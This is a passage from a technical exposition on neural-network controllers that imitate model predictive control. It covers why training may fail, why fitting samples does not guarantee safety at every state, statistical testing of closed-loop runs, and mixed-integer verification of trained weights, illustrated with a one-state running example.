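*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) summarises the best-known proofs, which concern networks that are very wide compared with the amount of data. In such a network, small changes to each weight can add up to a large change in the output. The output is then almost a linear function of the change in the weights, and for a linear model every local minimum of a squared loss is also a global minimum. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020) proved fast convergence to zero training loss when the square root of the number of weights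 exceeds the number of data points. For the 88,341 pairs that Karg and Lucia collected for the pendulum on a cart, this condition would require about 7.8 billion weights.

These proofs show that a network can fit a finite data set, but not that it equals the target outside that set. With unlimited data, no finite network meets the width condition.

A second group of proofs does handle the loss over a whole distribution. They show that, under suitable conditions, training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer reaches the global minimum. Huang and colleagues point out that these proofs give little guidance on how wide a finite network must be.

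A third group of papers examines whether a small network can recover its target exactly. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers of a two-neuron ReLU network at once can learn any linear target from finitely many Gaussian samples. Such a target is a linear control law whose input limits never take effect. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) covers targets with many neurons whose weight vectors all lie in one plane, and proves that every local minimum with non-negative output weights is an exact fit.

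The second theorem does not cover the clipped controller. A sum of ReLUs with non-negative output weights is convex, so its slope never decreases, even with an added linear term. The target's slope falls from 0 to −2 at x = −0.5 and rises back to 0 at x = 0.5, so the network needs output weights of both signs. The same is true of any control law that moves from one input limit to the other along a straight line of states.

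Sandbrink and colleagues analysed two-neuron networks without biases, assuming unlimited Gaussian data and output weights that are always optimal for the current hidden layer. They found no bad minima when the target network's two output weights had the same sign. When the signs differed, the trained network could get stuck with both of its neurons matching the same target neuron.

### Would a better algorithm help?

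These traps affect gradient descent, but another algorithm might avoid them. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) study how hard training is for any algorithm. The problem is to decide whether a given architecture with one hidden layer has weights that achieve a target error on a finite data set.

With one output, this question is NP-complete. No known algorithm answers every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. With two outputs, Bertschinger and colleagues prove that the question is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables with integer coefficients has a real root. This is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem and probably harder. The result holds even with two inputs, ReLU neurons, a target error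 of zero and only 13 different output values in the data.

Earlier proofs used more unusual networks. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, traces the first version to Zhang in 1992, who used networks with some weights fixed in advance. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) removed that condition but chose connection patterns that made training difficult. Bertschinger and colleagues show that fully connected networks can be just as hard to train.

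Some data sets containing only whole numbers provably have exact fits only with irrational weights. A computer that stores weights to a fixed number of digits cannot represent such a fit exactly, although rounded weights may be close enough in practice.

If the data come from a target that an assured architecture can represent, weights that fit the data exist, but finding them can still be hard. An algorithm that quickly produced exact, easily checked weights whenever they existed would also determine whether they exist, because one could run it and check the result.

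However, these results concern the worst case, so they do not show that data from a control law are hard to fit. Bertschinger and colleagues stress that good heuristics may still exist. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids the search when the law's pieces are known. The problem also becomes easy when hidden neurons outnumber data points, because an exact fit then always exists unless two data points have the same input but different outputs.

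### Networks that no algorithm can compute

Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) prove in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that for some problems accurate networks exist but no algorithm can compute them, however long it runs. Hardness results, by contrast, concern how long an algorithm must run.

Their problems involve recovering a signal from fewer measurements than unknowns, as in some medical imaging. The solution minimises a cost that favours signals with few non-zero entries. The training algorithm receives the problem's matrix and the measurements only as approximations, though it can request as many digits as it likes. Their preprint, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2021), gives the result in terms of correct digits. For any whole number K above 2 and any number of samples L, there are classes of problems for which all of the following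 hold:

- No algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute a network correct to K digits with probability greater than ½.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but any algorithm that does so needs arbitrarily many training data.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits with at most L training samples.

A problem with two unknowns shows how approximate inputs can have this effect. Minimise |z₁| + |z₂| subject to az₁ + bz₂ = 1, where a and b are both close to 1. The minimiser is (1/a, 0) if a is larger and (0, 1/b) if b is larger. Suppose a and b are equal. The algorithm must give an answer after reading finitely many digits of a and b, and those digits are also consistent with a slightly larger a or a slightly larger b. The two possible minimisers are far apart, so no answer can be close to both.

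Colbrook and colleagues also trained two kinds of network on three classes of problems, each with a barrier at a different level of accuracy. The errors remained at roughly 0.3, 0.003 and a few millionths, in line with the theorem.

The example does not carry over to the MPC laws considered here. Their quadratic cost is strictly convex, so each state has only one optimal input sequence, with no distant minimiser that an algorithm could mistake for it. The theorem does show that a network can exist even when no algorithm can compute it. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) similarly proves that, in training, no algorithm can compute loss-minimising weights for a certain small architecture. That result concerns the weights, and different weights may still produce nearly the same controller.

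### The routing problem in lattice networks

Most of the results above on traps and convergence concern networks with one hidden layer. Two-level lattice networks present a further difficulty because, in Ferlez and Shoukry's construction, each minimum network must receive the right subset of affine pieces. A routing matrix can describe these connections. Each row supplies one input of one minimum network, and must contain a 1 in the column of the piece to copy and zeros elsewhere.

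In the one-state architecture, each row of the routing matrix selects one of three pieces, which is a discrete choice. The architecture has four minimum networks with three inputs each, so the matrix has 12 rows and there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible routings. Many of these work, but others cannot represent the target whatever the pieces are. For example, if every minimum network receives copies of a single piece, the output is the maximum of those pieces, which is convex and so cannot match the nonconvex target.

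Gradient descent takes small steps, so it must pass through mixtures to move a 1 from one column to another. A row halfway between the pieces 1 and −2x produces 0.5 − x, which is not a piece of the target. The loss may rise along the way, and training would then leave the wrong routing in place.

An engineer can remove the discrete choice by giving every input of every minimum network its own trainable affine function. The existence guarantee still holds, because these functions can be copies of the right pieces, but training now has to learn each copy separately. If the weights that compute the maximums and minimums stay fixed, the output at any state normally depends on only one of these affine functions, and only that one receives a gradient. A function that doesn't determine the output at any state receives no gradient, like the inactive neurons in the first example.

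Networks outside control can also be hard to train even when an exact solution exists. *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks* studies a deep architecture that has a known exact solution and is exponentially smaller than the corresponding shallow network. In simulations, the deep architecture was significantly harder to train than the shallow one. Adding a few neurons, mainly in the first hidden layer, improved training, even though the exact solution does not need them.

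### The inverted-pendulum experiment

In the second half of their 2020 paper, Ferlez and colleagues trained a lattice network to control an inverted pendulum, choosing an architecture with 400 affine pieces. The network learned to imitate an expert controller designed with Pessoa, a software tool that constructs controllers from specifications. The specification was to bring the angle into [−1, 1] radians and the angular velocity into [−0.5, 0.5], and then keep them there. They sampled the state space uniformly to collect 8,400 pairs of states and the expert's control inputs, and trained the network on these pairs with Keras, a machine-learning library.

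They then simulated the trained controller from two starting states. The first had an angle of 0.7 and an angular velocity of 0.5. The second had an angle of −0.4 and an angular velocity of 1, which is outside the range the specification requires. The controller met the specification in both simulations.

These runs show that training can produce a lattice controller that works from at least two states. Ferlez and colleagues do not prove that it works from any others. They also do not report the network's largest error, how many training attempts they made or how an ordinary network performed on the same data. The experiment therefore does not show how often the routing problem causes training to fail. The architecture theorem does not support the result either, because its assumptions do not hold for this pendulum.

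Any guarantee for the trained network would have to state the set of starting states from which it works, and simulations from two starting states cannot determine that set. The set excludes some states in the permitted range, because the experiment limits the torque to between −6 and 6. In the paper's model, gravity accelerates the pendulum outwards at 19.6 sin θ, where θ is the angle from upright, while the strongest correcting torque accelerates it inwards at 24 cos θ. Gravity is stronger beyond about 0.89 radians, so a pendulum that starts at rest at 0.95 radians, inside the permitted range, will leave that range whatever the controller does.

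## Why a good fit to data is not a guarantee at every state

Even if training avoids these problems and finds weights that match every sample exactly, the controller can still be wrong at states between the samples. A safety specification applies to those states too.

### One extra neuron

Adding a third neuron to the exact two-neuron network of the running example gives

u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1) + 25·ReLU(x − 3.96).

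The new term is zero up to x = 3.96 and rises to 1 at x = 4. At x = 4 the target outputs −1 but the network outputs 0, so the state moves from 4 to 4.8. At 4.8 the network's output, clipped to the input limits, is 1, so the state moves to 6.76. Every run that starts above about 3.97 escapes this way.

The fault barely raises the average error. Over [−4, 4] the root-mean-square error is about 0.04, while the maximum error is 1, five times the tolerance of 0.2 that preserves invariance. The faulty interval is 0.5% of the range, so 100 uniform random samples all miss it with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61, in which case the loss on the samples is exactly zero.

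Recording runs of the target controller is a less efficient way to find the fault. One step of the target's closed loop takes every state into [−3.8, 3.8], so a run can visit the faulty interval only at its first state. A hundred runs of ten steps each give 1,000 data pairs, but the probability of missing the fault is still 0.61. If all the runs start below 3.96, they never visit the faulty interval.

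The construction does not depend on the value 3.96. If s is the largest sampled state, the term ReLU(x − s)/(4 − s) is zero at every sample and 1 at x = 4. For any finite set of samples that leaves out the state 4, the three-neuron architecture therefore contains a network that has zero loss and sends 4 to 4.8. Adding samples closer to the edge only requires a steeper third neuron.

The two-neuron architecture does not have this problem once there are three samples on each of the target's three pieces. Its output can bend at most twice, and matching all nine samples requires both bends, one between each pair of neighbouring pieces, so the only function that fits is the target.

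The third neuron doesn't affect the existence guarantee, because its output weight can be zero. But it also allows wrong networks that fit the data as well as the right one. This matters for assured architectures because they tend to have a lot of spare capacity, like AReN's 60 neurons for this target.

Training may not produce a network with such a spike, but trained networks do have large errors in small regions. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy is Intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 uniform samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large.

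### How many samples uniform accuracy needs

Berner and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any method needs. The target is an unknown ReLU network with d inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It has L layers (L − 1 of them hidden, with L at least 3) of up to 3d neurons, and no weight exceeds c in absolute value. A method may evaluate the target at m points and must then produce a function within ε of it everywhere. If the method succeeds for every target in this class, then

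m ≥ (cᴸ(3d)ᴸ⁻² / 512ε)ᵈ.

In the bound, the number of inputs d is the outer exponent and the depth L is an exponent inside the brackets. With four states, weights of at most 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is only 30 samples for two hidden layers, but it rises to about 630,000 for three and 13 billion for four.

The proof uses the same idea as the third neuron. ReLU networks in the class can produce a "bump", a function that is zero everywhere except in one small cube. If the input space is divided into more than m such cubes, at least one contains none of the m points the method samples. The method gets m zeros whether the target is zero everywhere or is a bump in that empty cube, so it must give the same answer in both cases. In at least one case, that answer is wrong by at least half the bump's height. Choosing each point based on earlier results does not help, because those results are all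 zeros too. Random choices do not help much either, since with enough cubes at least half of them stay empty. Deeper networks can fit taller bumps into cubes of the same size, because each layer can multiply the slope.

A bump that occupies a tiny cube adds little to the average error, whatever its height. The number of samples needed for good accuracy in mean squared error therefore grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the size of the network, according to standard results. A practical number of samples can be enough for good average accuracy but too few for good accuracy at every state. The standard results assume that the method finds the best fit to the data, which may itself be hard.

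The lower bound concerns the worst target in the class. For every method there is some network it gets wrong, but that network may look nothing like a useful controller. Berner and colleagues leave open whether typical targets are also hard. They trained 8,640 networks to copy randomly chosen networks, with one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest errors were clearly above the average error, and with one input the largest errors seemed to stop shrinking as the number of samples increased.

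Knowing more about the target can remove the difficulty. For example, if a polynomial in one variable is known to have degree less than m, then m samples determine it exactly. For an MPC law, solving the optimisation at one state gives the formula for the whole surrounding region. An engineer who has both the target's formula and the trained weights can compute the worst error exactly without samples, as the next section explains.

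### The price of a slope limit

A limit on how steep the functions are rules out tall, narrow bumps. In the running example, the target's slope is at most 2 in absolute value. Suppose the trained network's slope is provably at most 3. The difference between the two functions then changes by at most 5 per unit of x. If the network matches the target exactly at samples spaced h apart, and every state is within h/2 of a sample, the error is at most 5h/2. Setting h = 0.08 keeps the error within the tolerance of 0.2 and divides [−4, 4] into 100 cells with one sample at the centre of each.

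This is a valid proof of invariance, and it excludes the faulty network, whose third neuron has a slope of 25. But the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of states. With d states, each ranging over an interval of length 8, the same spacing needs 100ᵈ samples, even if the slope limits hold for the largest change in any one state. Four states need 100 million samples, while Karg and Lucia's 88,341 samples for the pendulum on a cart would make a grid with only about 17 points per side. If the network misses the samples by up to 0.1, that error uses up half the tolerance, so the spacing must halve and the number of samples grows by a further factor of 2ᵈ.

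Berner and colleagues use a similar argument to prove an upper bound, showing that a fine enough grid always works for their class. The number of samples is again exponential in d. A slope limit therefore makes an otherwise impossible task feasible when d is small.

The limit on the network's slope must also be derived, and a limit based only on the size of the weights is usually far too high. For a network with two inputs, six hidden layers of ten neurons and weights of at most 1, multiplying the standard bounds for the layers gives a limit of about 1.4 million.

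### Errors that compound in the closed loop

A small average error over the target controller's own runs, unlike a small error at every state, does not keep the closed loop safe. A small error can move the system to a state that the target controller would never have reached, where the network's error may be larger.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this can happen even in systems that look easy to control. A learner sees n runs of an expert controller, each H steps long. It does not know the system's dynamics and cannot try anything out. The system and the expert are both smooth, and the system is stable in a strong sense. If two runs start at x₁ and x′₁ and receive inputs uₖ and u′ₖ, then

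‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖, with ρ < 1 and k running from 1 to t.

The effect of any disturbance therefore fades exponentially. This holds both without a controller and with the expert in the loop.

They construct families of such problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's runs to about εₙ, a quantity that shrinks as n grows. Yet for any algorithm that returns a "simple" controller, some problem in the family has an error in closed-loop operation of at least a constant times

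min{1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²)}.

A simple controller reacts only to the current state, and its slope is at most L and changes at a rate of at most M. Any random noise it adds must have the same distribution at every state. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

The proof rests on a pair of linear systems x⁺ = Ax + u with two states and two inputs. For one choice of the paper's parameter, the matrices (with rows separated by semicolons) are

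A₁ = [1.4, 0.6; −0.6, 0.2] and A₂ = [−0.9, 0.6; 0, 0.2].

Both systems are stable without control, and each has its own expert. When the first state variable is zero, the experts apply the same input, both systems respond identically, and the variable stays at zero. A learner that sees only runs starting with this variable at zero cannot determine which system it has, or how to react when the variable is not zero.

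The learner still has to choose some gain a from the first state to the first input. If it copies the expert's response to the second state, each step multiplies the first state by 1.4 + a in one system and by a − 0.9 in the other. Stability requires a to lie between −2.4 and −0.4 in the first system and between −0.1 and 1.9 in the second, so no gain stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes errors grow by 15% per step in either system. Applying no input would be stable in both, but it would not imitate the expert. The initial error comes from some runs that begin in another region, where the expert follows a nonlinear function that the learner can estimate only to within about εₙ. That estimation error makes the first state non-zero.

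Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on the nonlinear version of this problem. During training, the error on held-out expert data fell while the closed-loop cost rose. Over long runs, random inputs did better than every learned controller, because the system is stable without control.

The theorem applies only partly to networks that imitate MPC. An engineer with an MPC controller also has a model of the system, and can reject any network that fails to stabilise the model. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the closed loop with the trained network satisfies the stability condition above, the network's closed-loop error is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times its average error on the expert's runs, however long the run. A ReLU network also has bends, so it is not smooth enough to count as simple. But if it is affine around the origin, the argument about the gain a still applies there.

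For systems that are unstable without control, they prove a stronger result, in which the factor is 2ᴴ and no learning algorithm can avoid it. The proof needs at least 8 ln(2H) states, which is 43 for a run of 100 steps, so it does not cover the running example or a four-state pendulum, although both are unstable without control.

Better data can limit this growth. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert stabilises the system and the expert's runs spread smoothly over the surrounding states, the closed-loop error of ordinary imitation grows only in proportion to H. Runs that all stay on one line, as in the pair of systems above, do not have this spread.

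*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that robotics engineers already use. The first is action chunking, in which the network predicts several inputs at once and the system applies them without looking at the state in between. If the system is stable without control, earlier errors fade during each chunk, because the network does not respond to them and so cannot amplify them. With long enough chunks, the closed-loop error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's runs, whatever the horizon. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. The system must apply the whole chunk, since predicting several inputs and using only the first does not give this protection. Chunking would do harm in the running example, because any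 error there grows by a fifth at every step without feedback.

The second remedy is for systems that are unstable without control. The engineer adds noise to the expert's inputs but records the inputs the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small disturbances. Zhang and colleagues prove that this keeps the error from growing exponentially if the system and the expert are smooth and the expert's closed loop is stable. Some runs must remain free of noise because, in a nonlinear system, noise shifts the runs away from the expert's normal path, and training only on shifted runs can leave an error that more data will not remove.

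Noise only adds states near the expert's runs. In the running example, if all runs start below 3.96 and the noise is at most 0.2, the state never gets above 3.952, so the data still include no states in the faulty interval. With the faulty network, the state stays safe from those starting points but escapes when it starts at x = 4. The bounds of Zhang and colleagues also concern an average over starting states drawn from the same distribution as the data.

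### Testing whole runs

If a proof for every state takes too much computation, one can estimate how often the trained controller works. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, combine such an estimate with a robust MPC design. They tighten the constraints of the MPC problem so that the controller remains safe and stable even when every control input is wrong by up to a chosen η. A network whose uniform error is at most η would also be safe and stable. Since they cannot guarantee that training will keep the error within this bound, they test the trained network.

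Each test starts from a state drawn at random from a chosen distribution and simulates the closed loop with the network in control. The run ends when the state enters a small region around the target point, where a simpler controller with its own proof takes over. The test succeeds if the network stays within η of the MPC law at every state in the run. The simulation uses the network's own inputs, so it includes any compounding of errors. Each run counts as one sample because successive states within a run are not independent.

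Let p be the number of runs, μ̃ the share that succeeded and μ the true probability of success. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples can stray from its expected value, gives

P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2pε²).

With confidence 1 − δ, the true probability μ is at least μ̃ − √(ln(2/δ)/2p). This formula does not include the number of states, so the test does not need the 100ᵈ samples that the grid argument requires.

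Hertneck and colleagues applied the method to a simulated chemical reactor with two states, allowing an error of at most η = 0.0051. An earlier robust design would have allowed at most 10⁻⁴¹ here, which no training could achieve. They trained a network with 102 hidden neurons on 1.6 million samples and then simulated 34,980 runs, of which 99.87% succeeded. About 45 runs exceeded the tolerance, though some of these may still have been safe. At 99% confidence the margin is 0.87 percentage points, so they could claim a success probability of at least 99%. The procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core computer.

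The 99% confidence accounts for the chance that the randomly chosen test runs are unrepresentative, while the 99% success probability is the share of starting states, weighted by the chosen distribution, from which the controller works. The remaining 1% may contain states from which it always fails.

The three-neuron controller would pass such a test. With starting states drawn uniformly from [−4, 4], its error exceeds 0.2 only on runs that start above 3.968, which is 0.4% of the range. In 100,000 runs, the share of successes would be very close to 99.6%, with a margin of about 0.5 percentage points at 99% confidence. The claim that at least 99% of runs succeed would therefore be correct, but the system would still escape every time it started at x = 4. If the real system often starts near the edge of its range, uniform sampling also overstates how often the controller will work.

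Repeated testing is a further weakness of Hertneck and colleagues' procedure. If the test fails, they add more runs and test again, and if it keeps failing, they retrain. The confidence formula holds only for a single test with p fixed in advance, and each repetition gives an inadequate controller another chance to pass.

Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, allow for several candidates from the start. They test M controllers on the same N simulated runs and decide in advance how many failures, k, to tolerate. With confidence 1 − δ, every controller with at most k failures has a failure probability of at most ε if

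N ≥ (1/ε)(k + ln(M/δ) + √(2k ln(M/δ))).

For one controller, 461 runs without a failure are enough to claim 99% success at 99% confidence. With Hoeffding's inequality, the same claim would take about 26,500 runs. Testing ten controllers instead of one raises the number only from 461 to 691. If Hertneck and colleagues had decided beforehand to tolerate 45 failures, this formula would have let them claim 99.8% success from their 34,980 runs.

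Karg and colleagues can also test quantities other than success or failure, such as the largest constraint violation during a run. They use the method on a simulated kite that tows a boat in changing wind, with noisy measurements. Their result covers only the fixed length of their runs, whereas Hertneck and colleagues continue each run until the simpler controller can take over.

Others have used Hoeffding's inequality in similar ways. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) uses the approach for a robot arm because a specified error is hard to guarantee at every state, especially with deep networks. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes related frameworks by Cao and Gopaluni (2020) and Li and colleagues (2022).

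*Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) checks stability and constraints directly on the simulated runs and, by default, averages the two results with equal weight. With an average of 0.99, as few as 98% of runs could satisfy both requirements, because different runs may fail each one.

More runs can bring the proven share closer to 100%, but no finite number can reach it. By the formula of Karg and colleagues, claiming 99.9999% at 99% confidence would take about 4.6 million runs without a failure.

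## Checking the weights that training produced

Testing shows what a controller does only from the states tried. Once training ends, the weights give a formula for the controller's output at every state. A proof can start from that formula, without relying on how training found the weights or on any theorem about the architecture.

### A check by hand

Suppose that training the two-neuron architecture of the running example stopped at

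u = 1.02 − 1.05·ReLU(1.9x + 0.95) + 1.05·ReLU(1.9x − 0.95).

The output bends where the expression inside a ReLU is zero, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. It is 1.02 below −0.5, 0.0225 − 1.995x in the middle and −0.975 above 0.5. The next state, 1.2x + u, is therefore affine on the same three intervals, and an affine function on an interval takes its largest and smallest values at the ends. Four evaluations cover every state in [−4, 4]:

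| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.02 | −3.78 |
| −0.5 | 1.02 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | −0.975 | −0.375 |
| 4 | −0.975 | 3.825 |

All four next states lie in [−4, 4], so the set is invariant. This trained-network guarantee covers every state in the set and does not depend on random samples or a confidence level. The same method detects the fault in the previous section's three-neuron network, which random samples can easily miss. That network's output has one more bend, at x = 3.96, so the check needs five evaluations. The evaluation at x = 4 gives a next state of 4.8, which is outside the set.

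The proof covers only invariance. At every state below −0.5, the network's control input is 1.02, which exceeds the limit of 1. The state also settles near 0.0125, the solution of x = 1.2x + 0.0225 − 1.995x, instead of at the origin. This happens in every run that starts in [−4, 4].

In this case, lowering the constant 1.02 to 0.9975 fixes both faults. The output at the origin becomes zero, and the input stays between −0.9975 and 0.9975. This changes the controller, so the earlier proof no longer applies, but four more evaluations show that [−4, 4] is still invariant.

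### Turning the check into an optimisation problem

With several state variables, the bends are surfaces that cut the state space into regions, and there may be too many regions to list. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) and *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) each write the network and the MPC law as a single mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then searches for the state at which the two controllers differ most.

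Each neuron needs one binary variable s, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Let z be the neuron's input and y = max(0, z) its output. Because the states are bounded, z lies between some limits L < 0 and U > 0. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Us and y ≤ z − L(1 − s).

If s = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. If s = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly with only linear inequalities and one binary variable.

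The encoding of the MPC law uses its optimality conditions, so nobody has to compute its pieces. In the notation of the first section, where z stands for the sequence of inputs, z is optimal exactly when there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 and slacks r ≥ 0 with

Hz + Gᵀλ = 0 and Gz + r = W + Sx,

and when, for each constraint i, either λᵢ or rᵢ is zero. Only the "either/or" part is not linear. One binary variable σᵢ per constraint handles it, through λᵢ ≤ Kσᵢ and rᵢ ≤ K(1 − σᵢ), where K is a number large enough never to matter otherwise.

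The solver now maximises the difference between the two outputs over all permitted states. The target in the running example is a two-neuron network rather than an MPC law, so the program needs four binary variables. The maximum difference is 0.025, which occurs at every state from 0.5 upwards. This is far below the tolerance of 0.2 and so gives a second proof of invariance.

Most solvers use branch and bound. They first let each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an easy linear program whose answer is at least as large as the true maximum. They then fix one variable to 0 and to 1 in turn, solve both cases, and repeat with the other variables. The solver discards a branch if its upper bound is below an error already found elsewhere. Throughout the search, the solver keeps the largest error found so far and an upper bound on the true maximum, so an engineer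 who only needs the error to be below a tolerance can stop as soon as the upper bound falls below it.

### Why the limits on each neuron matter

The limits L and U don't change the exact solution, but they strongly affect how long the solver takes. When the solver relaxes a neuron's binary variable, an input of 0 can produce any output up to −UL/(U − L), although the true output is 0. For the first neuron above, L = −6.65 and U = 8.55, so the relaxed output can reach 3.74. With loose limits of −100 and 100, it could reach 50, and the upper bounds would be too weak to discard many branches. Tight limits can also show that a neuron is always on or always off in the region of interest, so it needs no binary variable.

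*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) describes several ways to compute these limits. The one that requires the least computation passes an interval through the network layer by layer. On the running example, this gives a range of −12.76 to 12.80 for the next state, when the true range is −3.78 to 3.825. The computed range is too wide because the method bounds the two neurons independently, even though above x = 0.5 both grow at the same rate and cancel. In deep networks, the overestimate grows exponentially with the number of layers.

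A method called CROWN propagates linear formulas instead of plain intervals, so it keeps some of these relationships. Solving two optimisation problems per neuron, for the smallest and largest value of its input, gives even tighter bounds. Solving them exactly can take almost as much computation as the original check, so Sosnin and Tsay also consider linear relaxations of these problems and a version that handles one layer at a time.

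### From a small error to a stable closed loop

A worst-case error needs a tolerance to compare it with. A line of arithmetic gave 0.2 for the running example. Fabiani and Goulart derive a tolerance for any linear system with a stabilising MPC law by treating the network's error e(x) as a disturbance:

x⁺ = Ax + Bu_MPC(x) + Be(x).

Let V(x) be the optimal cost of the MPC problem starting from x. Under the exact MPC law, V shrinks at each step to at most γ times its previous value, with γ below 1. The error can push V back up, but only by a limited amount, so that

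V(x⁺) ≤ γV(x) + sDē.

Here ē is the worst-case error, D is a limit on how steeply V changes with the state, and s accounts for the size of B. Now take the largest c for which the set of states with V ≤ c lies inside the permitted states. If

ē < (ρ − γ)c/(sD) for some ρ between γ and 1,

the state never leaves that set. It moves into a smaller set around the origin, and until it gets there V shrinks by at least the factor ρ at every step. A value of ρ close to 1 allows a larger error but guarantees only slow progress.

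As in the running example, an error within the tolerance can still keep the state from settling at the origin, so the error has to shrink along with the state. Near the origin the MPC law is a single linear gain, and the size of the state decays at least as fast as a constant C times λᵏ after k steps, with λ below 1. The additional condition limits the slope (Lipschitz constant) of the error in that region:

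slope of e < −λ ln λ/(s′C),

where s′ again accounts for B. If the smaller set lies inside the region where the MPC law is linear, the two conditions together imply exponential convergence to the origin.

The proof also uses e(0) = 0, which the theorem does not list among its conditions. The network from the hand check does not meet this condition. Its target is linear near the origin, with λ = 0.8 and C = 1, so the slope limit is about 0.179. The slope of the error there is only 0.005, and the worst-case error of 0.025 is well within its tolerance. The state still settles at 0.0125 instead of 0, because the error at the origin is 0.0225. An engineer who uses this result must therefore check the output at the origin separately.

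### Sizes and run times

Fabiani and Goulart tested their conditions on rows of two to four masses joined by springs and dampers, with four to eight states and up to three inputs. They trained each network on 20,000 samples of the MPC law and ran the checks on a quad-core laptop. The limits from the two conditions are in brackets:

| System | Neurons | Worst error (limit) | Time | Slope of error (limit) | Time |
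|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 41 | 0.002 (1.52) | 13 s | 0.17 (0.19) | 8 s |
| b | 42 | 0.007 (1.78) | 225 s | 0.02 (0.21) | 0.8 s |
| c | 73 | 0.283 (1) | 1,179 s | 1.49 (0.14) | 278 s |
| d | 62 | 0.009 (0.72) | 825 s | 0.04 (0.12) | 43 s |
| e | 62 | 0.007 (0.71) | 1,083 s | 0.001 (0.12) | 36 s |
| f | 63 | 0.031 (0.47) | 2,126 s | 0.8 (0.1) | 1,371 s |

For systems a and b, finding the worst error took less time than computing the explicit MPC law, which has 2,235 regions for a and 9,161 for b. For the other four systems, Fabiani and Goulart stopped computing the explicit law after an hour, but they could still compute the worst error. Adding an input slowed the worst-error computation much more than adding a mass did.

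All six networks meet the error condition, but c and f fail the slope condition, so the method does not prove that they bring the state to the origin. In simulation, their average cost over 1,000 runs was only about 0.001% above that of the MPC law.

Two details weaken the error condition as evidence. Fabiani and Goulart computed the errors exactly but estimated c and D numerically, so the limits themselves are not proved. For systems a and b, the limit is also so loose that a controller that always outputs zero would meet it, because the inputs can't exceed 1 in size and its error is therefore at most 1. This makes physical sense, since the springs and dampers bring the masses to rest without any control. A system that is unstable without control would be a harder test.

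### Checking stability without a tolerance

Schwan and colleagues design a robust MPC law for a DC-DC power converter, a circuit with two states and one input, so that it tolerates input errors of up to 0.1. They then train a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to imitate it. Using a solver, they find that the network's worst-case error is 0.073, which is within the tolerance. The network therefore satisfies the constraints and brings the state into a small set around its target from every state where the robust problem has a solution. Inside that set, a linear controller with its own proof can take over.

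Schwan and colleagues contrast their run times with the 500 hours that Hertneck and colleagues needed for a statistical guarantee on a nonlinear reactor. The comparison is not quite fair, because the encoding above does not cover a nonlinear MPC law.

Their other method does without an error tolerance and asks directly whether the MPC cost V falls at every step when the network is in control:

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −ε‖x‖² for every x in a chosen region, with x⁺ = Ax + Bu_NN(x).

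To find a state that violates this inequality, the solver minimises V(x) − V(x⁺) − ε‖x‖². V(x) is itself a minimum over input sequences, so the same minimisation computes it. V(x⁺) has a minus sign, so without further constraints the minimisation would favour a costly input sequence from x⁺ over the optimal one. Adding the optimality conditions as constraints prevents this. The objective is a difference of two quadratic functions, so the program is generally harder to solve than the linear one for the worst-case error.

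If the minimum is not negative, the cost falls throughout the region. The state could still leave the region, so the stability proof applies to a set of the form V ≤ b that lies inside the region. Schwan and colleagues state that the network must output zero at the origin, after shifting the target point to zero.

The direct check is less conservative because not every error is harmful. An error may push the state in a helpful direction or occur where the cost is falling quickly anyway. On the same converter, a simplified version of an ordinary MPC law had a worst-case error of 0.24 on an input that ranges only from 0 to 1, yet Schwan and colleagues proved it stable. On a double integrator (a frictionless mass pushed by a force), none of their networks met Fabiani and Goulart's conditions for reaching the origin, but the direct check certified several, including some very small ones.

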